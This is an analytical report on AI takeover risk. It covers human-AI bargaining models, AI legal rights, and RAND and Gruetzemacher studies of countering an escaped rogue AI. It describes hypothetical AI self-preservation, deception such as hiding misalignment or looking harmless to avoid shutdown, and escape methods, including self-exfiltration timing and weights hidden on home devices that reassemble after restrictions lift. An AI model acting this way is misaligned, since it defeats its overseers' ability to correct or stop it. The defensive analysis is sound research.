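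AI 2027 itself strongly limits that process. Its 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, do as much thinking as 15 million researchers, but they speed up AI progress only about 50-fold because they don't have enough computers to test all their ideas. If the need for experiments limited progress even more, the same copies might speed it up only fivefold, and a year of progress would take more than ten weeks instead of about one.

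Christiano expects AI to improve itself much as human researchers improve it now, and to get better at this gradually. He doesn't think there is a point at which an AI becomes clever enough to improve itself and suddenly leaves people behind. He also expects AI that could double the pace of AI research to speed up alignment research greatly, so developers would gain some of the help they needed as the danger grew. Yudkowsky's fear that developers couldn't tell good alignment research from bad applies here too, because they would have to check work that a misaligned AI might have written.

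Governments and companies can also influence the pace. Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and favours a treaty restricting the most advanced computer hardware. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since written "AI 2040", a plan for delaying superintelligence in which the United States and China become so open about their AI research that neither has to race the other.

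### Software and factories

Software could have a fast takeoff while factories had a slow one, because even a superintelligence that designed power stations would have to wait for people or machines to build them.

AI 2027 allows for some of this delay. In its scenario, software reaches superintelligence in nine months, but robots need another two and a half years before the AI is ready to do without people. AI 2027 assumes that an economy run entirely by robots could double in about a year, because a modern car factory already produces its own weight in cars in less time than that. It suggests that the economy might eventually double in weeks, as some plant and insect populations do.

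Reaching the story's starting point of a million robots a month by the end of 2028 may be harder than the growth that follows. Counterpoint's forecast for 2026 works out at only about 4,000 humanoids a month, so output would have to double roughly every four months from mid-2026. The story's factories also make other kinds of robot, and an AI could direct human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, as Agent-5 does. But if the construction took ten years instead of two and a half, people would have four times as long to find out what the AI intended.

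Slow construction would also delay people's own defences. An improvement in computer security can reach millions of machines overnight, but people would have to install Buterin's air filters in homes, schools and hospitals one building at a time. The AI he wants to defend against might need only a laboratory to make the disease the filters are meant to stop.

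## Would people and AIs of similar strength fight or make a deal?

People and an AI that could each lose a war both have a reason to negotiate, because war destroys things that both sides want. If they could agree on how a war would probably go, they could divide everything accordingly and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used this reasoning to ask why countries ever fight. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's "bargaining model" to people and AIs with conflicting goals and argues that the conditions that usually keep the peace may be missing.

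### What each side would accept

Suppose people and an AI are dividing a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys a share d of the pot. The AI can expect p(1 − d) from a war, so it will accept any peaceful share at least that large. People can expect (1 − p)(1 − d), so they will let the AI have anything that leaves them at least that much. Both sides therefore prefer peace if the AI's share x satisfies

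p(1 − d) ≤ x ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

If the AI has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, then p = 0.5 and d = 0.2. Each side expects 0.4 from fighting, so any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 is at least as good for both as war. The width of this range always equals d, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that the side under threat always does better by giving way, however much it has to concede, if any deal will hold and both sides know the chance of winning (p) and the share of the stakes that war would destroy (d). If an AI had a 70 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of the stakes, the AI would demand at least 0.56 of the total. People who agreed to that would keep 0.44, but they could expect only 0.24 from a war.

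The most the weaker side can keep shrinks towards zero as the stronger side becomes sure of winning and war would destroy less of the pot. If the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning (p = 0.99) and war would destroy 1 per cent of the pot (d = 0.01), people could keep at most about 2 per cent. With p = 0.999 and d = 0.001, they could keep at most 0.2 per cent. Near-certain victory isn't enough to shrink their share this far if war would still be destructive. With p = 0.99 but a fifth of the pot destroyed, people could keep as much as 21 per cent. An AI that relied on power stations run by people might face such a war, because it could lose much of what it wanted even if it won. It would have less to lose once it had its own robots and factories.

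Goldstein accepts that his analysis doesn't apply to vastly stronger systems. People who step on an anthill don't bargain with the ants, because they lose almost nothing by fighting. He considers AIs with roughly human-level power, which could carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks or chemical and biological terrorism but couldn't be sure of winning. He calls this a wide middle range of ability. In a fast takeoff, an AI might pass through it in weeks, leaving people hardly any time to start negotiating.

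The model also treats each side as a single decision-maker. Goldstein doesn't think AIs would need a formal government to act together. They might begin by going on strike against the companies that use their labour, then pool money, vote online and pay for their own protection. Even a poorly coordinated group could fight a guerrilla war inside an existing country, and he notes that most wars today are civil wars. But loose coordination is a bigger obstacle to peace than to war, because a few hostile AIs can start a conflict, while a deal is worth little if the AIs that agree to it can't restrain the rest.

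### Misjudging the other side's strength

Both sides may expect to win. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent, but people put it at 40 per cent. With d = 0.2, the AI demands at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and people will concede no more than 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, so no deal satisfies both, although each side is acting sensibly given what it believes. In general, no deal is possible when the AI's estimate of its own chances exceeds people's estimate of them by more than d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points here.

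Goldstein thinks disagreements of this kind are unusually likely between people and AIs. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. There have been no earlier wars between people and AIs to learn from, and much of the fighting might be over computer networks instead of territory. Biological weapons that would devastate people might do nothing to an AI. Developers can't read an AI's plans from its internal workings, and an AI that behaves predictably in tests may behave differently in a new situation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) raises the same worry about rival countries, since AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

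These difficulties make a war's outcome uncertain, but uncertainty alone doesn't cause a war. If both sides were equally unsure, they might both put the odds at 50 per cent and settle. Goldstein's argument depends on the two sides disagreeing about the odds. He expects this because people and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently and because many people are likely to underestimate AIs. Either side may also bluff to get better terms, and bluffs are harder to detect when neither side can measure the other's strength well.

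He therefore recommends better tests of AI capabilities, war games involving AI and more research on how AI systems work internally. But better information can also make peace less likely. Powell describes how the British government became less willing to accommodate Hitler in 1939 as it grew surer of his aims. People who discovered what a misaligned AI wanted might also choose to fight rather than give it any of what it wanted.

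Misjudgement is also a better explanation for why wars start than for why they last. Fighting shows each side how strong the other is, so after a few years both should know roughly what a fair settlement would be. Yet Powell reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. He doubts that ignorance could explain wars this long, and looks instead at whether the two sides could trust each other to keep a settlement. A war with AIs might be an exception, because if an AI kept improving during the fighting, what people had learned about it would go out of date.

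### When one side is growing stronger

Even with perfect information, people might attack an AI because they expect it to become stronger. Historians call this a preventive war. Goldstein's examples include Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and Germany's decision to go to war in 1914, which some scholars think was meant to stop Russia from growing stronger.

A two-period example, devised for this report, shows how the speed of the change matters. The pot is worth 1 in each period. If there is a war in the first period, the winner keeps 1 − d in both periods. The AI's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and p₂ in the second. If people choose peace at first, the most they can get in the first period is the whole pot. In the second period the AI concedes only the minimum needed to stop people from fighting, which is (1 − p₂)(1 − d). People therefore do better by fighting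 early if

2(1 − p₁)(1 − d) > 1 + (1 − p₂)(1 − d)

Let d = 0.2 and p₁ = 0.2, so that people would probably win an early war. The table compares a slow and a fast rise in the AI's strength.

| AI's chance of winning in period two | People's expected total from fighting early | The most people can get by waiting | Do people fight early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.28 | 1.48 | No |
| 95% | 1.28 | 1.04 | Yes |

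People switch from waiting to fighting when p₂ passes 65 per cent. In the fast case, fighting would still be better for them even if they could get the best terms the AI would accept in the second period. They would then keep 0.24 instead of 0.04, so waiting would give them 1.24 in total, compared with 1.28 from fighting.

A deal could make both sides better off than the early war, even in the fast case. If people took the whole pot in the first period and 0.4 of it in the second, they would have 1.4 in total and the AI would have 0.6, compared with an expected 1.28 and 0.32 from the war. But the deal requires the AI to hand over 0.4 in the second period, when people could force it to give up at most 0.04. People have no reason to rely on the AI's promise unless it can prove in advance that it will keep it.

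The damage from fighting also matters. If people could shut the AI down in the first period with so little damage that d was only 0.02, they would want to do so whenever they expected p₂ to exceed about 42 per cent. An AI that understood this would have a reason to look weak and harmless. Goldstein adds that it might instead attack first if it expected people to attack.

Striking first can be an advantage in itself. Powell considers two sides whose chance of winning rises if they attack first and falls by the same amount if the other side does. Suppose they are otherwise equal, the change is 15 percentage points, and fighting destroys 20% of what is at stake. Whoever attacks first can expect 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the original total. A peaceful split can't give both sides that much, so at least one of them will want to attack. People who could cut off an AI only by surprise, and an AI that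 could escape only by surprise, would be in this situation even if neither expected to grow stronger.

#### Gradual changes

Powell derives a general condition for war between two sides that care about the future almost as much as the present. If the growing side's chance of winning will rise by Δ before they can next bargain, the other side will fight when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. With d = 0.2, that means a rise of more than 25 percentage points. If an AI's chance rose from 20 to 95 per cent in ten equal steps, no step would be large enough to make war unavoidable, but the same rise in one step would cause a war.

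The length of a step depends on how quickly people can negotiate. If a government needs six months to agree terms, the relevant change in the AI's strength is the change over six months. A rise that takes two years might allow four rounds of bargaining, while one that takes a month allows none. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AIs from improving other AIs. In the two-period example, people could avoid a war by keeping p₂ below 65 per cent, provided they could enforce that limit.

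Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied a harder case, in which concessions change the balance of power. Two countries bargain over territory, and whichever holds more is more likely to win the next war. Fearon proved that if the odds of winning change smoothly with the amount of territory, the weaker country won't fight, even though every concession invites another demand. The stronger country can always find a demand small enough that accepting it is no worse than fighting. War becomes possible when a small concession causes a sudden jump in the odds, as it might if it gave an army a foothold across a river.

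Peace in Fearon's model can end very badly for one side. Suppose each country's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, a war would harm the weaker country as much as losing the whole territory for two rounds, and each country values the next round at 90 per cent of the present one. By Fearon's formula, the country making the demands can take another 2 per cent of the territory every round. Starting from an equal division, it would own everything after 25 rounds, and its opponent would never have been better off fighting. The side that starts behind loses almost everything if small gains greatly improve the odds of winning, but the two sides settle at a stable division if small gains improve the odds only slightly.

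Several things that people and AIs might bargain over would change the balance of power. Goldstein discusses two of them, an AI's right to improve itself and a switch that lets people turn it off. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right would make the AI somewhat stronger. Fearon's result suggests that this is too pessimistic, since a small and predictable gain in strength needn't cause a war. The off-switch is a harder problem, because an AI's chances of winning may jump suddenly once it has disabled the last reliable way to stop it.

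### Keeping a war limited

A war between people and AIs could be limited, with each side trying to improve its position before a settlement, or total, with each trying to destroy the other. Goldstein represents the choice with these payoffs, listing side A's first.

| | B fights a limited war | B fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| A fights a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| A fights a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

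Each side does best if both show restraint, but a side that shows restraint alone gets nothing. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can form such expectations without talking to each other, by noticing the same obvious stopping places, called focal points. A coastline is one, since an army has either crossed the water or it hasn't. The distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons is another. Many of these limits work because both sides have something similar to lose, as when each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own.

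Goldstein doubts that people and AIs would share enough such limits. An AI may have no cities or civilians, so the two sides could not agree to spare each other's. It has little to fear from germs or poison gas, so it would gain little from a mutual ban on them. Its data centres may stand inside human cities, where bombing them would kill people nearby. He suggests creating similarities, for example by separating civilian AIs from military ones or by giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica. Another idea, which he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a list that matches each human city with a group of computers that people would destroy if the AI destroyed that city.

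An exchange of this kind would deter an AI only if it valued those computers and couldn't move its copies elsewhere. People and AIs may have more reason to spare the electricity grid, because both would suffer if it failed. Still, a lack of focal points better explains why a war might become total than why it would start, and Goldstein mainly uses it to explain escalation.

### Would legal rights help?

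*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes the default outcome between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by trying to destroy or permanently disempower it, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The paper proposes giving AIs some legal rights to make peace more attractive.

Salib and Goldstein have in mind the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. A right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little to change an AI's incentives, because it would give the AI nothing to lose by fighting. An AI that could own property and enforce contracts could earn what it wanted through many small trades. Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains from such trade would far exceed the gains from war, as they often do between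 countries that depend on each other economically. Their argument is based on human safety and doesn't require AIs to have feelings or interests that matter morally.

Small trades are less risky for people than one large settlement, because if an AI takes payment for software and doesn't deliver it, they lose only that payment and stop dealing with it. Each completed trade also gives both sides a reason to expect the next. But an AI that succeeds in taking over can't be punished by losing future business, so trade restrains it only while the income it expects from peace is worth more to it than its chance of taking everything.

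Shifts in power make that balance less stable. An AI that is likely to win, and that has robots to do what people once did for it, gains less from trade and more from war. Giving AIs property rights could speed up this shift. Grace noted that an AI's earnings may at present go to its owner, which limits the AI's power. An AI that kept its earnings could buy data centres and factories, so the right that gave it a stake in peace would also make it stronger. A cap on what AIs could own might slow this down, but it would also make peace less valuable to them.

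An AI's incentive to make a deal also depends on how long it expects to last. Developers replace their models often, and an AI that expects to be retired within months won't benefit from decades of trade unless it cares what happens to its successors or its property. Rights would therefore work better if they gave an AI some assurance about its future, but that assurance could conflict with people's wish to shut it down when something goes wrong.

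### Why a much stronger AI might spare people

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks what would happen if an AI were too strong for anyone to punish. He imagines an AI that cares nothing for human welfare and wants to make paperclips, but needs zinc that people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If people would lose less by punishing theft than they would from the theft itself, they will punish it, so the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

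In the first of these cases, governments can't punish the AI, but people can move their production to the territory of a rival AI that steals less. The local AI then takes only part of what people make, because it would lose most of its future income if they left. This works only if the AIs compete. Finnveden expects misaligned AIs to cooperate against people, which would leave people with nowhere better to go.

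If people can't leave, Thompson thinks the AI may still behave like a tax collector and not like a robber. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about dictators, who gain from their subjects' prosperity if they expect to rule for a long time. Let S be what the AI gets by stealing everything once, s what it can steal in each later period from people who have lost the means and the will to produce, and T what it gets each period by taxing them. If δ is the value it places on the next period relative to the present one, it prefers taxation when

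δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose stealing would bring in 10 units of zinc this year and 1 unit in every later year, while taxation would bring in 4 units every year. The AI would choose taxation if it valued next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it could live indefinitely. He warns that training AIs to care only about the near future might backfire, since it would give them more reason to steal. Grace's point about short-term goals could still hold, because such goals might make an AI less likely to seek power but more destructive if it already had power.

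In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it cares too little about the future.

The models show that a stronger party doesn't always gain by destroying a weaker one. But they assume that people remain the AI's best source of zinc. If the AI could seize the mines and use robots to extract 5 units a year, stealing would yield more than taxation every year, however patient the AI was. A more patient AI would have a stronger reason to build the robots. Thompson replies that people might keep a comparative advantage, meaning the AI would leave mining to them because its own computers had more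 valuable work to do. This shows that some exchange could be worthwhile, but not that people would earn enough to live on or that the AI would leave them the land they needed.

Thompson's payoffs also leave out the reason Yudkowsky gives for an AI to kill people, that they might build a rival AI. And the threat to stop production is effective only if the AI can't force people to work. Thompson considers enslavement and argues that a patient owner would feed, educate and look after its workers if that made them more productive. Those workers would be alive, but they would already have lost the contest for control.

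He suggests that if an AI were self-sufficient and wanted nothing people owned, people might pay it to avoid harming them, as residents might pay a factory to pollute less. It is hard to see what they could offer, because the payment would have to be something the AI values and can't easily take. Someone would also have to make sure the AI kept its side of the agreement.

### Would either side keep its word?

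Making a deal is easier than enforcing one. Powell shows this with disputes over things that can't be divided, such as who should have final authority. The two sides could avoid the destruction of a war by drawing lots, with each side's chance of winning the draw equal to its chance of winning the war. He compares this to a business dispute, where binding arbitration is cheaper than going to court but useless if the loser can ignore the result. People and AIs would have no higher authority to make the loser comply, unless other AIs were strong and trustworthy enough to do it.

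An AI's record of keeping promises would be weak evidence that it would keep future ones. A misaligned AI that expected to grow stronger would have good reason to honour small agreements until it was strong enough to break a large one. It is also unclear whom an agreement would bind. One copy of a system might accept terms that another copy rejected, and a successor with different goals might not consider itself bound by them.

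The AI would also have reasons to distrust humans. A company that promised not to delete it could change its mind, go bankrupt or come under a new government's orders. Its developers might retrain it so that it no longer wanted what they had promised to give it. Legal rights could make human promises more credible, since courts would enforce them, but legislatures could usually repeal those rights.

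Some forms of agreement depend less on trust. People could pay an AI as it worked, or release computing power a little at a time, so that neither side had much to gain by cheating at any point. These arrangements suit a slow change in the balance of power, because they offer little protection against an AI that becomes able to win between one installment and the next.

Bargaining also requires people to know that they are doing it. Goldstein expects many people to think of AIs as obedient servants even after the AIs have become capable opponents. In the bargaining model, even people who were certain of victory would gain by offering a small concession, because they would lose something in a war even if they won. But people who thought of the AI as a tool would offer nothing, since it wouldn't occur to them that the AI could refuse.

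To propose a deal, an AI that had hidden its misalignment would have to admit that its goals differed from its developers' and that it might fight for those goals. If the developers could still switch it off, they might do so in response. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs might make this admission safer, if an AI could rely on those rights before it revealed anything.

People might hand over the things they could have bargained with. A company that lets an AI manage its servers, or an army that puts one in charge of its drones, strengthens the AI's position much as a transfer of territory does in Fearon's model. The weaker country in that model sees each demand and compares it with what it would lose by fighting. People who regarded each step as an ordinary business decision would not make that comparison. An AI that could count on more steps like these would have little reason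 to reveal itself and negotiate.

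## What could people do against an AI that had escaped control?

People may discover that an AI is misaligned only after copies of it have started running on computers its developers don't control. Their options then depend mostly on how many copies there are and whether anyone knows where they are running.

### While the AI is in one place

Suppose an AI agent has escaped to rented servers in a single data centre. The owner can shut those servers down or disconnect them from the network. If nobody can tell which servers the agent is using, the owner can isolate the whole building or cut its power. That stops the agent, though other customers lose service for a while.

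Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls this stage the "self-exfiltration window", a short period when an AI already operates independently but still depends on computers that people can identify. The window could be very short. If the AI's weights take up a terabyte, they can cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes, although the AI also needs suitable computers at the other end.

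Local measures are much less effective once the AI has spread. If it has copies in 20 places and people have an independent 95 per cent chance of finding and stopping each one, their chance of stopping them all is about 36 per cent. Any surviving copy could make more. Gruetzemacher expects the problem to grow abruptly once an AI gets beyond one data centre, because it probably won't be in only two or three. Some copies might run on home computers, which no government could easily find and switch off one by one. According to Vox, ordinary commercial models already run across several data centres, so an AI might be in more than one building before it tried to escape.

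### Nuclear explosions high above the ground

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, November 2025), Vermeer considers what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He looks for measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice, and chooses three: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI sent against the rogue one.

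A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground emits gamma rays, which knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, producing an electromagnetic pulse that induces voltages in wires below. Vermeer focuses on the first and fastest part of the pulse, known as E1. E1 peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which would induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. That could permanently damage small electronic components. Above a certain size, bigger warheads hardly increase the peak.

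The pulse is this strong only over a limited area. It generally reaches peak strength at ground level only if the warhead explodes less than 100 kilometres up. The pulse might then cover more than a million square kilometres, but it would exceed three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000, an area roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The detonations couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long that takes.

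Buildings would also protect the equipment inside them. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, so the same short wire would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Concrete and masonry provide less but still significant protection. Longer wires pick up more energy, and a slower part of the pulse can damage power lines, so the attack might do more harm to the electricity grid than to the computers it was meant to destroy. That could still stop the AI by cutting off its power, but the people fighting it would lose power too.

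Vermeer argues that this option makes sense only under four assumptions:

- The pulse would disable enough of the equipment the AI needs, which people can't establish without setting one off.
- The United States has enough suitable warheads and the means to deliver them.
- The attack would harm the AI's ability to reach its goals more than people's ability to survive and keep fighting.
- Other nuclear powers would not mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

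He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold. If people knew which data centres the AI was using, they could cut the power to those instead. They would need a wide-area pulse mainly if they didn't know where the AI was, which is also when they would need the most warheads.

### Shutting down the internet

Copies of an AI on separate computers need a network to spread further and to coordinate with each other. Shutting down the internet would deny them that network, but engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail. Vermeer considers attacking its routing, its domain name system and its physical connections.

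The internet consists of many separately run networks, which use the border gateway protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If the largest operators, known as Tier 1 providers, all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. For this to cut off an escaped AI, the United States would have to gain control of nearly all these companies simultaneously, although most are probably based abroad. The withdrawal would also have to take effect quickly, and monitoring systems might reverse it automatically. Finally, the AI would have to be unable to set up fast routes through smaller and private networks. Vermeer doubts this condition most, since a very capable AI might set up such routes easily.

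People could instead exploit BGPSec, a security system that uses cryptographic certificates to check routing announcements. The certificates depend on five regional registries, so someone who controlled the registries' keys could make other networks reject genuine announcements. But few networks use the system. In a 2022 survey of organisations that had signed up to a routing-security initiative, only 15 per cent had reviewed or tested an early version.

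The domain name system translates the names people type into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This makes it easier for the American government to act, and Vermeer thinks the system might be the easier target. However, the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other machines store recent answers, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day after a shutdown. An AI could also keep its own list of numerical addresses and never look up a name, so losing the system might hinder people more than the AI.

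People could also disconnect internet cables and the exchange points where networks pass traffic to each other. Undersea cables carry more than 99 per cent of intercontinental traffic, and much of the traffic between networks passes through over a thousand exchange points. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. Stopping all traffic quickly enough to help would be physically impossible, because thousands of people would have to disconnect equipment at hundreds of sites, and satellites, domestic networks and companies' private cables would still provide other routes.

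Gruetzemacher replies that a response could be useful without shutting down the whole network, though he expects an AI to keep spreading through what remained. Slowing the network could keep a large AI from spreading much further, but it would do less to stop existing copies from acting together. At one megabit per second, transferring a terabyte of weights would take about three months instead of 13 minutes, while a short message telling every copy to attack would still arrive almost immediately.

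None of these measures would remove copies of the AI already running. People would have to find and delete them without the internet, while banks, emergency services and industrial plants struggled with the same loss of communications.

### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer's third option is to counter the rogue AI with narrower AI systems that have little or no freedom to set their own goals. He describes two kinds, and no one has built either for this purpose.

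His RAND colleague Edward Geist came up with the idea behind the first, "digital vermin". These programs would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would have to break into computers and adapt quickly enough to avoid being wiped out. Ideally people could switch them off afterwards, but the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it first.

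The second kind, "hunter/killer AI", would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need to be good at hacking, capable enough to beat an opponent that adapted, and reliably under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may conflict, because restrictions that keep the hunter under control could also make it lose. But it would have a large advantage in computing power, because people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only what it could steal.

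That advantage would be greatest soon after an escape, before the rogue AI had earned or seized many computers of its own. People would need to have the hunter ready beforehand, since building and testing one could take longer than the rogue AI took to spread. If they built it with the same methods as the rogue AI, it might have the same flaws, and they could end up with two uncontrolled systems that were expert at breaking into computers.

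Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. He suggests using the measures in layers: AI tools first, then an internet shutdown to hinder any surviving copies, and the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. The AI tools come first because any that reach their targets through the internet can't do so once people have shut it down. He also thinks governments would have better options if they agreed on local and national responses before a crisis, rather than relying on one country to act alone against the whole world's networks.

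### Deciding what to do

Officials would have to choose among such measures quickly, perhaps before they knew what they were fighting. RAND studied this kind of decision in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which simulated meetings of the National Security Council. RAND ran the exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

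In the scenario that Smith and colleagues describe, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents had carried it out. By then, the agents were taking control of factories. The agents didn't communicate, so their goals remained unknown.

The players cared most about finding out who was responsible, because the best response depended on the attacker. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. An AI able to plant false evidence might exploit this by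 making its attack look like the work of a rival state.

The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have penetrated, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In every run, they wanted to shut down infected machines without shutting down everything else, but they didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or whether the government could get the manufacturers, some of them foreign, to act in time. Some players thought robots would need physical off switches, since an AI that controlled a robot's software might disable any switch that relied on that software.

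Players in only two of the runs discussed what ordinary people should do. Some wanted civilians to help with defence, perhaps even by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others feared that vigilantes would destroy equipment the country needed and make the crisis worse. Neither run ended in agreement on this, but players in both wanted the government to have public messages ready.

The players' ideas for attacking the rogue AI ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who helped write the report on the exercise, told Vox the following month that people put forward "wild options" of this kind as though they were viable. The exercise shows what people might try under pressure, but it didn't test whether any of it would work. It also gave the players clear confirmation that AI agents were responsible, which a real government might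 never get.

### Extremely costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher tries to match the response to the kind of incident. He uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is extremely costly, people need a plan for stopping the AI and recovering afterwards. If it is impossible, no emergency plan will help, and people can only work beforehand to prevent such a situation.

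He divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI deliberately resists control, and accidental ones, in which no AI needs to have a hostile plan. For example, many AI agents might react to each other so quickly that they drain money or electricity from a system before people can intervene, much as automated traders can cause a sudden crash in share prices.

For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading or shut down nuclear reactors. They disconnect the systems, which people restart once they understand what went wrong. A hostile AI could adapt to the circuit breakers or wait for the restart, so against one he recommends increasingly severe measures, each kept in place until people have checked that the threat is gone. He sorts these measures into three classes.

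| Class | Measures against a hostile AI | Measures against an accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic off switches, closed test environments, human approval at set points |
| 1 | Cutting off networks, denying it computing power, coordinating with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing the national network, emergency limits on computing |
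| 2 | Shutting down electricity and production | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders |

The measures target five kinds of infrastructure that an AI needs to operate worldwide. Gruetzemacher lists them roughly in order of how much shutting them down would harm people: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and electricity. A class 0 response might affect a single data centre, while a class 2 response could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

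#### When to act

Gruetzemacher wants officials to be extremely confident that the threat is real before they take class 2 measures, but it isn't obvious how confident they should be. Suppose, for illustration, that shutting down electricity would kill 10 million people, that a rogue AI would otherwise kill a billion, and that the shutdown has an even chance of stopping it. If the threat is real, the shutdown prevents 500 million deaths on average, so it would be expected to save more lives than it took whenever the probability of a real threat was above 2 per cent. But a government that acted on a 2 per cent probability would, 49 times out of 50, be causing a disaster to stop a threat that didn't exist. Few leaders would do that, and those who waited for near certainty might act too late.

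He also suggests that people should take a class of measures once an incident has done about as much damage as the measures would. This rule suits an accident whose harm grows steadily, but it works poorly for a hostile AI, which might do almost no damage while it spread and prepared.

Preparation could make the decision easier. In the example, if food stores and backup supplies reduced deaths from the shutdown to 1 million, the break-even probability would fall to 0.2 per cent. Gruetzemacher thinks leaders would then be more willing to act, which might also deter an AI that was counting on their hesitation. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no government has acted on their findings.

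#### Keeping control possible

For impossible cases, Gruetzemacher advises keeping physical and mathematical barriers in an AI's way, because greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily help it get past them. For example, robots could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic code from human-controlled equipment. Hardware would check the code, so that hacked software couldn't skip the check. Large power stations could have physical off switches that couldn't be overridden through a computer network, and restarting a station could require two people to be present.

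This would preserve some of the advantage people now have from controlling electricity and machines. Gruetzemacher accepts that an AI might still persuade or deceive the people who held the codes, but he thinks forcing it to rely on such uncertain methods would help, because a failed attempt could expose it. He also calls these measures politically easier than slowing AI development. That may be true of a switch at one power station, but governments would have to impose the locks on robot makers in many countries. He concedes that many of the measures may have limited effect unless most of the world adopts them.

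### Removing the last copy

If people stop the AI's attack by shutting down networks and data centres, then restore everything while copies of the AI survive, the attack may soon resume. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, from "threat neutralization", which removes it.

He writes that an AI could prepare for this by splitting its weights into pieces and hiding them on many people's home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program found reports that governments were lifting their restrictions, it would reassemble the AI and give it a prompt written before the shutdown. The AI might run very slowly on such devices, but it would have more information about how people respond to an escape than it had the first time.

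Gruetzemacher thinks hunter/killer AI may be more useful at this stage than during the initial emergency, since it can't cut off an AI's power or connections as quickly as a shutdown can. People could be almost certain of success if they replaced the affected computers and network equipment, or kept them disconnected indefinitely. He doubts they would do either unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. If a hidden AI stayed quiet, people would be more tempted to reconnect everything, and each extra week of shutdown would further harm supplies of food and medicine.

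### Warning signs and government plans

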